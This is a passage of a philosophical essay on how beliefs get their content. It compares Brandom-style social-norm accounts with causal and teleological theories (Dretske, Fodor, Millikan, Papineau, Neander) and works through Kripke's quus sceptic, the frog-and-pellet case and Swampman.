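She might say that she learned a procedure for adding two numbers, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But the sceptic can treat "count" just as he treated "plus". Perhaps by "count" she meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5.

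A more promising reply is that Ana was *disposed* to answer 125, since she would have given that answer if someone had asked her last year. Kripke objects that this reply can't account for some mistakes. Suppose that Ana tends to forget to carry. She adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5, adds 6 and 5, and gets 115. If she means by "plus" whatever function her dispositions follow, then 115 is the right answer to the question as she understands it, and she hasn't made a mistake. Her dispositions also don't cover every sum, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she had read them. Kripke also objects that describing how Ana will answer doesn't explain why she should answer that way.

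One could count only the dispositions that Ana has when she is rested and careful. That might exclude her mistakes in carrying. But the sceptic can still ask why careful answers that fit plus should mean plus rather than quus, and he can ask the same about any principle that assigns meanings to dispositions. He may be asking for too much here. According to the 2015 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hattiangadi argues that a theorist who rejects the demand for an "ought" needs only some facts that fix the conditions of correctness, and is then less vulnerable to the sceptic's argument.

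The example extends beyond arithmetic. Let "quain" apply to rain until this morning and to sprinkler spray from then on. Every earlier belief of Ana's about rain fits quain equally well, and if she was thinking of quain, her belief this morning was true. Causal theories faced the disjunction problem because sprinkler spray also causes Ana's state. Kripke's sceptic can raise a similar problem even if spray had never caused that state before.

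### Objective, individual and shared norms

To separate rain from quain, we could try a norm that applies to Ana however things look to her, such as "believe that it is raining only if it is raining". But this norm cannot be the source of content, because we would have to know whether Ana's belief is about rain or quain before we could know whether it is subject to this norm or to a matching one about quain. It is also unclear how the norm could guide anyone. Boghossian suggested in 2003 that it is like "Buy low and sell high!", which is a norm even though it may not be obvious how to obey it. Glüer and Wikforss objected in 2009 that the problem is more serious, because Ana would need a view about whether it was raining before she could apply the norm, and the norm would then require her to hold whichever view she had reached.

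Biological functions would supply an objective standard without taking content for granted, but Cash rejects them on separate grounds. He can still keep the objective option's idea that Ana may be wrong however good her evidence is, because people who give and ask for reasons hold beliefs to the facts as well as to the evidence. Ben granted that the water on the window entitled Ana to her belief, but still told her she was wrong.

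Ana made no mistake by the standard of her own rationality. Using this standard to fix content is a problem because an interpreter can always make someone more rational by reinterpreting what she thinks. Suppose that a woman calls buildings "arcane" when they are old, never when they are obscure. Other English speakers can say that she misuses the word. But a thought has no public word for her to misuse. If she always reasons as though she were thinking that the buildings are ancient, it is natural to conclude that she *is* thinking this. Likewise, someone who answered 5 to Kripke's sum would be using quus correctly. Wittgenstein said of a person with only her own standard that whatever seems right to her will be right, and that we therefore can't speak of "right" here at all.

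Hannah Ginsborg tries to explain how a speaker can make mistakes without appealing to other speakers. On her account, an expression has a meaning for Ana if she is disposed to use it in a certain way and to regard those uses as appropriate. Regarding a use as appropriate, in Ginsborg's sense, doesn't require already grasping a rule or a meaning. If Ana forgets to carry once because she is tired, she has made a mistake, because she gave an answer that she wasn't generally disposed to give and wouldn't regard as appropriate.

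This account explains slips well, but settled errors less well. If Ana always forgets to carry and is always happy with the result, Ginsborg's conditions give us no reason to call this a mistake. Olivia Sultanescu makes the related objection that Ginsborg ensures that speakers have a view of their own usage, but not that the usage is correct or incorrect independently of that view. The social option adds another person, who could tell Ana that she had forgotten the 1.

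It doesn't follow that a whole community has to share the same norms. Michael Dummett thought that words have meaning only if a community uses them regularly, and that each speaker must therefore treat the common language as a standard. Davidson disagreed. He argued that speakers don't have to conform to any regularity on a given occasion to understand each other, and that even if they did, it wouldn't matter whether norms had produced that regularity. A listener can work out that the woman means "ancient". Davidson's argument is a problem for Cash, who locates the norms in the group. It is less of a problem for Brandom because he needs only people who keep score on one another.

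Cash can keep the individual option's idea that an agent's beliefs have to make sense together and make sense of what she does. Ben wouldn't attribute to Ana a belief that made nonsense of her picking up the umbrella. But the social option has to pass the test that the objective norm failed. If we could state the shared norms only by saying what people's beliefs are about, they too would presuppose the content they are meant to explain. Some of them pass easily. People may say "It's raining" when they see drops falling from clouds, and they should take it back when someone shows them a dry street. That norm connects circumstances, words and acts. It is much less clear whether every relevant norm can take this form.

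### Brandom on rules and regularities

Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* that shared norms don't consist of rules that people could state, and that they are more than what people regularly do.

One can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. Ana's rule might be "to add 57, count on 57 steps". If a further rule makes one way of counting on correct, she can also apply that rule correctly or incorrectly, and so needs another. Adding rules therefore never settles which application is correct. Brandom concludes that some performances must be correct in practice before anyone has formulated a rule for them.

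Boghossian notes that the regress is even more direct for thoughts. Suppose that having a belief requires following a rule, and following a rule requires an intention to follow it. The intention also has content, so it requires another rule and another intention. If we instead say that the rules are only implicit in what people do, we may be calling a mere habit a rule, a worry Quine raised in the 1930s.

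Brandom therefore needs implicit norms to be more than habits. He argues that they cannot be mere regularities, because any finite run of behaviour fits many patterns. For example, someone might write 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious pattern is 2*n*, where *n* is the place in the series, and the next number is 10. But the numbers also fit the formula 2*n* + (*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)(*n*−4), because the added part is zero for the first four places. In the fifth place the added part is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so the next number is 34. A pattern can be found for any other next number too. So if doing something correctly just meant continuing a pattern, nothing would ever be incorrect.

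This argument applies to communities as much as to individuals. All the sums that anyone has ever done involve numbers below some limit, so they all fit some version of quus. Adding Ben's sums to Ana's gives us more sums to look at but still no standard of correctness. People also correct each other's sums, but they have made only finitely many corrections, and these fit many patterns too. Brandom accepts this, and says that corrections can themselves be correct or incorrect, so that it is, in his phrase, "norms all the way down".

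But if we may say that the members of a community follow the norm for plus, even though no amount of behaviour determines the community's norms, then a defender of individual norms may ask to say the same about Ana on her own. The best answer is that in a practice, two people can disagree about the same sum. An answer that seems right to Ana may then not be right in Ben's eyes, and each can ask the other for reasons. Ana on her own can compare her answers only with each other. This gives the social option an advantage, but it doesn't explain why Ben's corrections should favour plus over quus. So the elimination of the other options is less conclusive than it appears in the numbered steps.

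### How ascriptions fix a target

A theory of content also has to distinguish what a belief represents from what the believer is applying it to. Brandom finds this distinction in two ways of reporting a belief. Ben can say, in words Ana would accept, that she believes that the water on the window is rain. He can also say *of the sprinkler's spray* that Ana believes it to be rain, although she would have rejected that description of the water because she didn't know about the sprinkler. Philosophers call the first kind of report *de dicto* (about what someone says) and the second *de re* (about the thing).

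In Brandom's courtroom example, a defence lawyer calls a man a trustworthy witness. The prosecutor, who thinks the man is a pathological liar, can say that the lawyer believes of a pathological liar that he is a trustworthy witness. The lawyer would never put it that way, but the prosecutor isn't claiming that the lawyer thinks pathological liars can be trustworthy.

In Ben's score, he attributes the commitment "it is rain" to Ana, while he himself is committed to the description "the sprinkler's spray". His sentence therefore gives both the content of her belief and its target, and shows that they don't match. Cash's claim that the norms of reason-giving constitute targets as well as contents depends on something like this. On Cummins's account, the function of a mechanism inside Ana would have to determine the target.

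A critic could object that Ben only reports a target that the belief already had. He can also get the target wrong. If a window cleaner had splashed the glass, his report that Ana took the sprinkler's spray for rain would be false. So no single report can fix the target. A defender of the practice account should say that the target is whatever people would be entitled to mention in such a report. When Ben challenged Ana, she pointed to the water on the window, which entitled him to treat her belief as answerable to that water.

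A natural-relation theorist will rightly add that Ana could point to the water only because light from it had reached her eyes, but light from the glass and the lawn had reached them too. Her pointing picks out the water because of how people interpret someone who points and talks about rain. So a causal connection seems necessary for a belief of this kind to have its target, but not enough to single that target out.

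The practice account can also distinguish Cummins's two people, who both conclude that the cat is in the basket. One was answering "What is in the basket?" and the other "Where is the cat?", and different challenges are appropriate to each. But people often look for a cat when no one has asked them a question. Then a defender of the account has to say which question the person *would* have been answering, and it is simpler to explain the case by a mechanism whose function is to locate the cat.

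### Thinking against the community

Even if shared norms give thoughts their contents, someone who disagrees with everybody can be right while thinking about the same thing as they are, at least in the simplest cases. Suppose that Ben and all his neighbours blame the sprinkler for the wet window, when in fact a short shower wet it before the pavement dried. Ana's belief that it had rained is then true, and everyone else is mistaken. The shared norms determine what would make her belief true, but whether it is true depends only on the weather.

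Meaning and opinion are harder to keep apart when the norms cover inferences. For Brandom, a claim gets part of its content from what people may properly infer from it, and people accept many inferences because of what they believe about the world. If everyone in a community infers "it is a fish" from "it is a whale", the first person to deny that whales are fish rejects an inference that helped to fix what "whale" meant. But she has surely discovered something about whales, and hasn't just changed what she means by the word.

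Tyler Burge used a similar point to argue that practice isn't the final source of content. A community may explain "sofa" by saying that sofas are things made for sitting on. Even the people who know most about sofas can rationally doubt this, and whether the explanation is right doesn't depend on what the community accepts. Burge concluded that the nature of the things people deal with ultimately determines content, a conclusion the causal theorist can welcome.

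Brandom answers that there are only individuals who keep score on each other, and the community has no point of view from which to issue a final verdict. Each individual distinguishes what others take to be true from what is true. The woman who denies that whales are fish can say *of whales* that her neighbours believe them to be fish, and they can say of the same animals that she believes them not to be. These reports give them a common subject to disagree about, even though they accept different inferences. Brandom also notes that "everyone believes that it is raining" and "it is raining" have different consequences, since a person can accept the first and deny the second without contradicting herself.

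This shows that people who keep score in Brandom's way *treat* truth as independent of what anyone believes. Critics still ask whether truth could really be independent if norms exist only because people take things to be correct. A defender can reply that the norms determine what the world must be like for a belief to be true, but not whether the world is that way. That reply seems adequate for the belief that whales are mammals, since whales would be mammals whatever anyone's norms were.

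Cash can't simply borrow Brandom's answer, because Cash treats the norms as belonging to the group. But he can say that the group shares a norm of giving up beliefs when the facts count against them. The woman can then criticize her neighbours' belief by appealing to a norm they accept. This works less well if everybody starts answering 5 when asked for 68 + 57. A lone dissenter could appeal to how people used to add, but Kripke's sceptic would reply that their past sums fit quus as well as plus.

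### Whether thoughts can depend on other people's thoughts

In *Thoughts and oughts*, Cash considers the worry that his account is viciously circular, because the people whose judgments give Ana's thoughts their content must already have thoughts with content.

The circle is wider than Ben's thoughts about Ana. Suppose she had picked up the umbrella in an empty house and put it back before Ben arrived. On the practice account, she would still have believed that it was raining, because anyone who knew the circumstances would have been entitled to attribute that belief to her. Her belief depends on norms for attributing beliefs, not on anyone having thought about her. But those norms are in force only because people generally uphold them, and upholding them seems to involve judging what others believe.

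Cash can reply that it needn't do so at the most basic level. In his thesis Cash describes practices as shared and enforced ways of acting, many of them tacit. Members of a group could shun someone who acts out of turn without having any thoughts about turns. People who already act together and correct each other in this way could then develop the practice of attributing beliefs, and only at that point would their states acquire contents. (How such norms could arise is a separate question, which Cash answers by appeal to natural selection among groups.)

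Brandom also begins with what people do. In the simplest cases, taking a performance to be correct is just rewarding it or letting it pass. But he has argued that no pattern of rewards and punishments determines a norm, so he adds that people can be right or wrong in what they reward. He aims to explain content in terms of norms, and doesn't promise to explain norms in terms of anything else. On this view, Ana's thoughts and Ben's can depend on each other without either coming first, as buying and selling do.

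Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss object that this leads to a regress. If a norm exists only because people correctly take something to be correct, a further norm must make it correct for them to take it that way, and that norm needs another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions that reading Brandom as an expressivist is a way out. On that reading, someone who says that a norm is in force expresses her own commitment rather than reporting a fact, so there is no endless series of facts to account for. But then Brandom would no longer be telling us which facts give Ana's belief its content, as the numbered argument was meant to do.

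Cash's reply avoids the regress because a group can enforce a way of acting without any prior thoughts or norms. But it faces Brandom's argument about regularities. People have corrected each other's talk of rain only finitely many times, and those corrections fit quain as well as rain. Brandom can say that the corrections are correct only if they concern rain, but he has to use the word "correct" to say so.

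## The rival account: content as a causal or biological relation

Defenders of the natural-relation account have to say which relation between Ana's brain and rain makes her belief a belief about rain, and that relation must allow for her mistake. They don't have to explain how shared norms arise, because the relation doesn't depend on them.

One old idea is that thoughts may represent things by resembling them, as pictures do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, dissatisfaction with this idea helped to revive interest in causes. Resemblance runs in both directions, but representation usually doesn't. A portrait of Brentano represents him, for example, but he doesn't represent the portrait. Causation runs only one way, as when the rain affects Ana's brain.

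### Dretske on information

Fred Dretske tried to build content out of information. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, even if nobody looks at them. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, put it, information is "perfectly objective", yet it seems to have the kind of intentionality that an analysis of cognition needs. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information* quotes his definition. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

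P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *k* is what the receiver already knows. Given *k*, the signal has to make it certain that *s* is *F*, and this must not have been certain from *k* alone. Suppose a peanut is under one of three cups, and Ana knows that it isn't under the first. If she lifts the second cup and finds nothing, she gets the information that the peanut is under the third. Someone who knew nothing about the first cup would not get that information from the same empty cup.

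A reductive theory of content can't use *k*, since knowledge already has content. Dretske therefore left it out when he turned to the simplest representations, and required only that certain background conditions hold. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives one of his examples. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them, the ringing would no longer indicate that a person was there.

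Suppose horses trigger a brain state, H, in daylight, and cows across the field also trigger it on dark nights. Out of 100 occurrences of H, horses trigger 95 and cows at night trigger 5. The probability that there is a horse, given H, is 0.95, so H doesn't carry the information that there is a horse. But the probability that there is a horse *or a cow at night*, given H, is 1. If H means whatever it carries information about, it means "horse or cow at night", which is the disjunction problem again.

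Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought that Dretske was wrong to require a probability of 1. If 0.95 were enough, H would carry the information that there is a horse even though there would sometimes be no horse. But H would also carry the information "horse or cow at night", and more reliably, so we would need some other reason to prefer "horse". A lower threshold also has odd results. If 0.9 is enough and a signal gives each of two independent claims a probability of 0.9, it carries the information that the first is true and the information that the second is true, but not the information that both are true, because the probability of that is only 0.81.

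### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to exclude the cow by comparing the two causal links. Cows at night trigger H only because horses do. If horses didn't trigger H, a dim shape that looked like a horse wouldn't either. The link from horses to H doesn't depend on cows in this way, since an observer with better eyesight would stop confusing cows with horses, but horses would still trigger H. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. On his theory, H means "horse" if it is a law that horses cause H, and if anything else that causes H does so only because horses do, while the link from horses to H doesn't depend on those other links.

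The theory also covers thoughts about absent things. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his own childhood cat, dog talk has caused a thought about a cat. Scott has made no mistake, but on a crude causal theory his thought would be about "cats or dog talk". Fodor can say that dog talk causes such thoughts in Scott only because cats do.

Fodor's theory faces a difficulty because horses could stop triggering H in different ways. If all horses acquired bright stripes, the observer might no longer recognize them, but cows at night would still have the old horse-like outline and would go on triggering H. The cow link would then survive without the horse link, which Fodor's theory doesn't allow. If the observer instead stopped responding to horse-like outlines, both links would fail together. Fodor needs to count the second kind of change and exclude the first. He can't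 justify this by saying that only in the second case has the observer stopped *taking such outlines for horses*, because that uses the notion the theory is supposed to explain.

The outline raises a similar problem. Horses trigger H through their outline, so H might mean "horse-like outline". Fodor answers that people can recognize horses in indefinitely many ways, such as by neighing or hoofprints, so no single appearance is essential. This is plausible for an adult human, but not for an animal that has only one way of detecting its prey.

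Fodor's laws also hold only for an "intact" perceiver and thinker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Presumably this is someone whose senses and brain are working as they should. If natural selection determines how they should work, then Fodor's theory relies on part of a biological theory of content, even though he became a fierce critic of such theories.

### Content from function

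Dretske had already turned to biology in 1986, when he proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Something can have a function without performing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a man's pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it from doing so.

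Defenders of such theories usually say that a thing's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured things of its type. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whereas the heart's thumping sound made no difference and so isn't a function. Learning can also select for effects within a lifetime. Functions of this kind set standards, since a heart that can't pump is defective. No "ought" follows from these standards, so they offer the sort of correctness that the anti-normativists wanted.

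Dretske saw a problem with his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them down into sediment with little oxygen, away from the oxygen-rich water that kills them. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen. But the magnets indicate low oxygen by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and if that is their function, they performed it perfectly.

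Dretske tried to solve this by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that there would be no fixed list of intermediate signals that its state could represent instead. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, and the list is then complete. The requirement also seems to exclude innate perception, and Dretske later appears to have given it up as a general condition on content.

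Ruth Millikan explains what a signal means by looking at how creatures use it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Millikan calls the first beaver the producer of the signal and the others its consumers. The slap's meaning depends on why beavers still respond to it by diving. Diving saved some of their ancestors when there was danger nearby, and only wasted energy when there was none. Danger is therefore the condition that explains how the response succeeded and why it persists, so a slap means that there is danger at that time and place. Millikan calls such a condition "Normal", with a capital letter because it needn't be usual.

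Her account also explains how a new signal can have content. A honey bee's dance varies in direction and length, and other bees fly in a corresponding direction for a corresponding distance. In the past, these flights have found nectar when the dance matched the nectar's location according to a rule. That rule also gives a definite content to a dance no bee has performed before. Within a single animal, the producer of a signal might be the visual system and the consumer a system that controls movement.

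According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), if a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and the biological purpose of B is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that would ensure that B achieves E. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau imagines that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. These calls would still mean "eagle", since looking up is useful only when there is an eagle, and missing an eagle is far worse than looking up for nothing. By the same reasoning, H could mean "horse" even if cows triggered it more often than horses did.

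Papineau also separates truth from success. A thirsty monkey believes that there is water in a stream and sets off towards it. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way. Its belief is false, and it gets water only by luck, because the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Nobody has to think about the monkey for its belief to have this content. On Papineau's view, a consumer interprets a representation by *acting* in a way that suits some condition, so he avoids the worry that interpreters' thoughts need interpreters of their own.

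Ana's belief is harder to explain. For human beings, Papineau starts with desires, each of which has the biological purpose of bringing something about. A belief is then true under the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. Ana's umbrella keeps off sprinkler spray as well as rain. Judged by this action alone, her belief is about falling water of any kind, and there was falling water outside her window. To show that her belief is about rain, Papineau has to look at other actions it would guide. It might lead her to cancel a picnic across town, which she would have no need to do because of a sprinkler on her lawn. He proposes comparing different sets of beliefs in roughly this way. But success also depends on conditions that people may have no beliefs about, such as gravity and the supply of oxygen. Even true beliefs therefore don't guarantee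 success, and his account needs some further repair.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. In the wild this often gets it an insect. If someone flicks a dark pellet past it, the frog snaps at the pellet too. Its visual system goes into the same state in both cases, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether this state represents a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing. The answer determines when the frog has made a mistake:

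| What sets off the state | If it means "fly" | If it means "frog food" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small, dark, edible beetle | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A dark pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Normal frogs don't try to eat hands, but frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, sometimes do.

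Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog's perceptual state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things in ancestral frogs' ponds were flies, and all the flies were small, dark and moving, then snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait *for* what made a difference to survival, just as it favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping. This reply is right, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because neither responding to small, dark, moving things nor getting food was a side effect. Ancestral frogs got food by responding to such things, and the response helped them survive by getting them food.

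Millikan holds that the frog's state means "frog food", because darting out the tongue fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they aimed. Nutritional value can't affect a frog's eyes, but she distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. Critics reply that the content should then be far more specific. An infected fly might kill the frog, and so might a crow standing nearby, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a specific state only if it received information about infections and crows, which it doesn't. But it receives no information about nutrition either, except through the fact that small, dark, moving things are often food. Millikan may be able to explain why that connection is enough for food while nothing similar holds for infections, but the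 eye's limits alone don't explain it.

In 1998 Papineau thought that the question had no single answer for animals without distinct beliefs and desires. In his 2016 theory, which also covers simpler animals, content depends on what he calls a mechanism's specific function. A heart's specific function is to pump. It also helps to circulate oxygen, but if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates, the heart has still performed its specific function. If the specific function of the frog's tongue-darting system is to supply food, the frog's state means "frog food", whether or not a crow then eats the frog. But one could also describe the system's immediate task as getting small objects into the frog's mouth, and catching a pellet would accomplish that.

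Karen Neander reached a different answer by starting from the frog's visual system. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The frog's visual system responds to a thing's size, darkness and movement. It has never responded to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a system for a sensitivity it doesn't have. So the content is "small, dark, moving thing", and a frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly.

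Neander's condition needs a second part, because the frog also responds to light in its eyes. Suppose selection favoured a system for producing R in response to both C and some nearer cause, such as light reflected from C. According to Neander, R represents C if responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round. Critics have questioned whether this fits the rest of her theory. Peter Schulte thinks it does, but that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, arguably including some cases of smell.

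Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory sets three conditions for a system to be representational, without dividing the animal into producers and consumers. The system has to bring about some outcome in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilized that outcome. And the system must bring it about through internal states that stand in some usable relation to the world, for instance by carrying information about it. In the frog's case, these conditions seem to favour food as the content of the frog's state, since feeding is the outcome that selection stabilized. But the state also carries information about small, dark, moving things, and both facts help to explain how the frog gets fed.

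Neander's main evidence for her answer comes from the science of vision. Researchers usually explain vision by supposing that an animal represents the visible surfaces of things before any deeper properties. If the frog's visual system represented *only* food, this order would make no sense. That is a good reason to accept the content she proposes for the state in the frog's visual pathways. It is a weaker reason to accept it for the state that controls the tongue, if there is a separate one, because that state could represent food on the basis of what the frog has seen.

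Nicholas Agar proposes a further candidate, "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes everything that mattered to selection. Manolo Martínez argues for something like "fly", because that natural kind explains why the prey's appearance and nutritional value go together. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* combines features of Millikan's and Martínez's theories, on the grounds that Millikan's framework removes only some of the indeterminacy.

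Dennett sees nothing wrong with indeterminacy here. Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's indeterminacy is mild, more like vagueness than a total failure of meaning, and that there is good reason not to expect it in human beliefs. The comparison with vagueness seems strained, because a vague word leaves us unsure about borderline cases, whereas the rival contents differ over a pellet, which is clearly not food and clearly small and dark. Even so, the frog that tries to eat a hand is wrong on all three interpretations in the table, so misrepresentation doesn't require a unique content.

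The hope that human thoughts are more determinate again faces the challenge of Kripke's sceptic, which Papic's doctoral thesis *The Persistence of Indeterminacy* (2024/25) raises against contemporary theories of content. Function theorists have a partial answer. They can exclude "quain", which applies to rain until this morning and to spray from then on, because selection and learning favour mechanisms for responding to properties that make a causal difference. Being rain made a difference to Ana's ancestors and to Ana as a child, and being quain made no further difference. The finite record of people's corrections could not exclude "quain" in this way. But the answer doesn't exclude "falling water", because being falling water made a difference too.

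*Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* quotes the philosopher William Lycan as saying that reductive theories of content are "in terrible shape and not getting better". Lycan considers this the best argument for dualism, the view that minds are not wholly physical. Veit inferred eliminativism from similar failures. If such failures can lead to such different conclusions, they don't give much support to either.

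### A duplicate without a history

Donald Davidson introduced Swampman in 1987 as a possible objection to his own view, on which content also depends on history. Swampman is an exact physical duplicate of Davidson, formed when particles come together by chance in a swamp. He walks to Davidson's house, greets the family and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But none of his parts is there because of what it did in the past. If functions come from selection and content comes from functions, he has no beliefs or desires and does not see anything.

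Many people find this hard to accept. Defenders of historical theories reply that our intuitions about design mislead us. Dretske imagined that a storm in a junkyard produces a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so it isn't malfunctioning, even though we are tempted to call it broken. This reply is less convincing for minds than for cars. If Swampman's brain is enough to give him a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and an experience like that already has content.

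Millikan and Neander compare content to water. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water was never possible, because water is H₂O. Likewise, we can imagine a Swampman with beliefs, but he is impossible if having a history is part of what beliefs are. The comparison defends the theory against the intuition that Swampman could have beliefs, but gives no independent reason to believe the theory. Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have beliefs, since his theory is only about what beliefs are in the actual world. Schulte objects that a reductionist can't allow this, because if a being could have beliefs without any functions, then having a belief doesn't consist in having a state with a certain function.

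Other theorists define function without appealing to history. On Bence Nanay's theory, roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions as soon as he exists. But critics have attacked this account of function heavily, and anyone who adopts it can no longer use the record of past successes to pick out a specific content, as Millikan did.

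The practice account seems at first to handle Swampman better. He gives reasons and answers challenges, and his neighbours treat him exactly as they treated Davidson. But followers of Wittgenstein stress the training that people share, and Swampman has had none. If being subject to the norms requires that training, the practice account also makes content depend on history.

### Whether function theorists borrow from reason-giving

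Cash objects to biological theories on different grounds. He argues in *The normativity problem* that selection doesn't single out functions determinate enough to make misrepresentation possible, and that when theorists describe a function precisely enough, they tacitly draw on human practices, especially that of giving intentional states as reasons for actions.

The charge would apply to the frog as follows. Ancestral frogs responded to small, dark, moving things, caught them, digested them and had offspring, and all of this helps explain why frogs still have the mechanism. A theorist picks out "getting food" as the function, and so counts snapping at a pellet as a mistake. But we choose that description because it makes sense of the frog in the way we make sense of each other, by saying that it wanted food and took the pellet for food. The content therefore comes from our practice of giving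 reasons rather than from natural selection.

At least one function theorist, Carolyn Price, openly relies on reason-giving. She does so in discussing Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, which were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state triggered by red things. These kimu like being in that state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Selection favours the mutation only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. Price defends it by arguing that content ascriptions are meant to make behaviour rational, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill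 than seeing red. Cash says such theorists need this kind of support. But Price's judgment about reasons is doubtful, since many people climb hills to see the sunrise.

But the charge doesn't apply to every function theorist. A theorist may guess that a frog's state means "food" by imagining what the frog wants, and then propose that other facts give the state that meaning. Geologists also rely on human practices to date a rock, but the rock's age doesn't depend on those practices. Cash needs to show that the theory's own conditions for content include reason-giving.

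It doesn't appear in Neander's theory. What a frog's visual system responds to is a causal question, which a researcher can investigate by moving pellets of different sizes and colours past the frog. Whether selection favoured that response is a historical question. But her theory escapes the charge by treating the frog as right about the pellet, which gives up the mistake that made the example interesting. Her theory also covers only sensory and perceptual states. As Millikan and others have pointed out, a thought about tomorrow can't be caused by tomorrow. Neander can fairly reply that such thoughts aren't perceptions, but neither is Ana's belief. The theory would have to show how a belief about rain develops from states that represent drops, streaks and grey light.

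Millikan's position is less secure. She identifies a state's content with the conditions that explain past success, and success always depends on many conditions. Some of her interpreters exclude oxygen and gravity by counting only conditions that don't normally hold when the state is absent, a restriction that doesn't depend on anyone's reasons. The infections and crows are harder to exclude. If nothing but our interest in making sense of the frog excluded them, Cash would be right about her theory. Nobody has shown that, and Millikan herself appeals to what the frog's eyes can detect. The drawback of her approach is that it assigns contents like the kimu's, which nobody would have guessed from what the animals can recognize.

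Shea defends his theory by pointing to how representations help in explanations. An observer who knows what a system's states represent can explain why it achieves its outcomes in varied circumstances, and why it sometimes fails. Explaining is also a human practice, as a follower of Cash could point out, but it differs from giving reasons, since one can explain how a bee finds nectar without holding the bee to any standard. Shea's theory may, however, make representation too common. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both cold and darkness barely meets his requirement of responding to different inputs, and some critics find his conditions for representation too weak.

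Michael Antony's related argument of 2006 concerns how scientists pair inner states with sentences that give their content, such as "there is food here". He asks which sentences are the right ones for which states. He expects the answer to come from an empirical account of how people make these pairings, and he thinks cognitive science will accept that answer. He argues that causal and biological theories are false because they imply answers that conflict with the empirical one.

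Antony's argument depends heavily on a prediction about what cognitive science will accept. Neander's frog example suggests that the practice of vision science and a theory based on function could agree. Most function theorists also want to know what content is, and don't claim to describe how people ascribe it. Their theory might correct the sentences that scientists now use, just as a chemist can tell people that some of the liquid they call "water" isn't water. Antony's argument would be stronger if the scientists' pairings explained everything that contents are supposed to explain, because a theory that disagreed with them would then have nothing left to explain.

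### The hard problem of content

In *Evolving Enactivism*, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection can give a state the job of tracking something, but they deny that this makes the state true or false. The frog's state guides its tongue towards certain things, and the tongue can miss. But in their view, guiding a tongue isn't the same as representing the world as being a certain way. They call the task of getting from tracking to content, using only natural facts, the Hard Problem of Content. They don't think function theorists can solve it, and they conclude that contentful minds depend on social practices.

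Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, read this objection as demanding that a theory explain both how states can be true or false and how a state can represent a thing in one way rather than another. They argue that Millikan's theory meets the first demand and does not need to meet the second.

Hutto and Myin assume that a function theorist must build content out of correlations. The correlation between smoke and fire is a fact about many fires, so giving a state the function of being correlated with something doesn't make any particular instance of that state true. Mann and Pain agree, but reply that Millikan relies on individual *correspondences*. The job of the bees that watch a dance determines a rule that matches each dance to a particular place. The dance is correct if there is nectar there and incorrect if there isn't.

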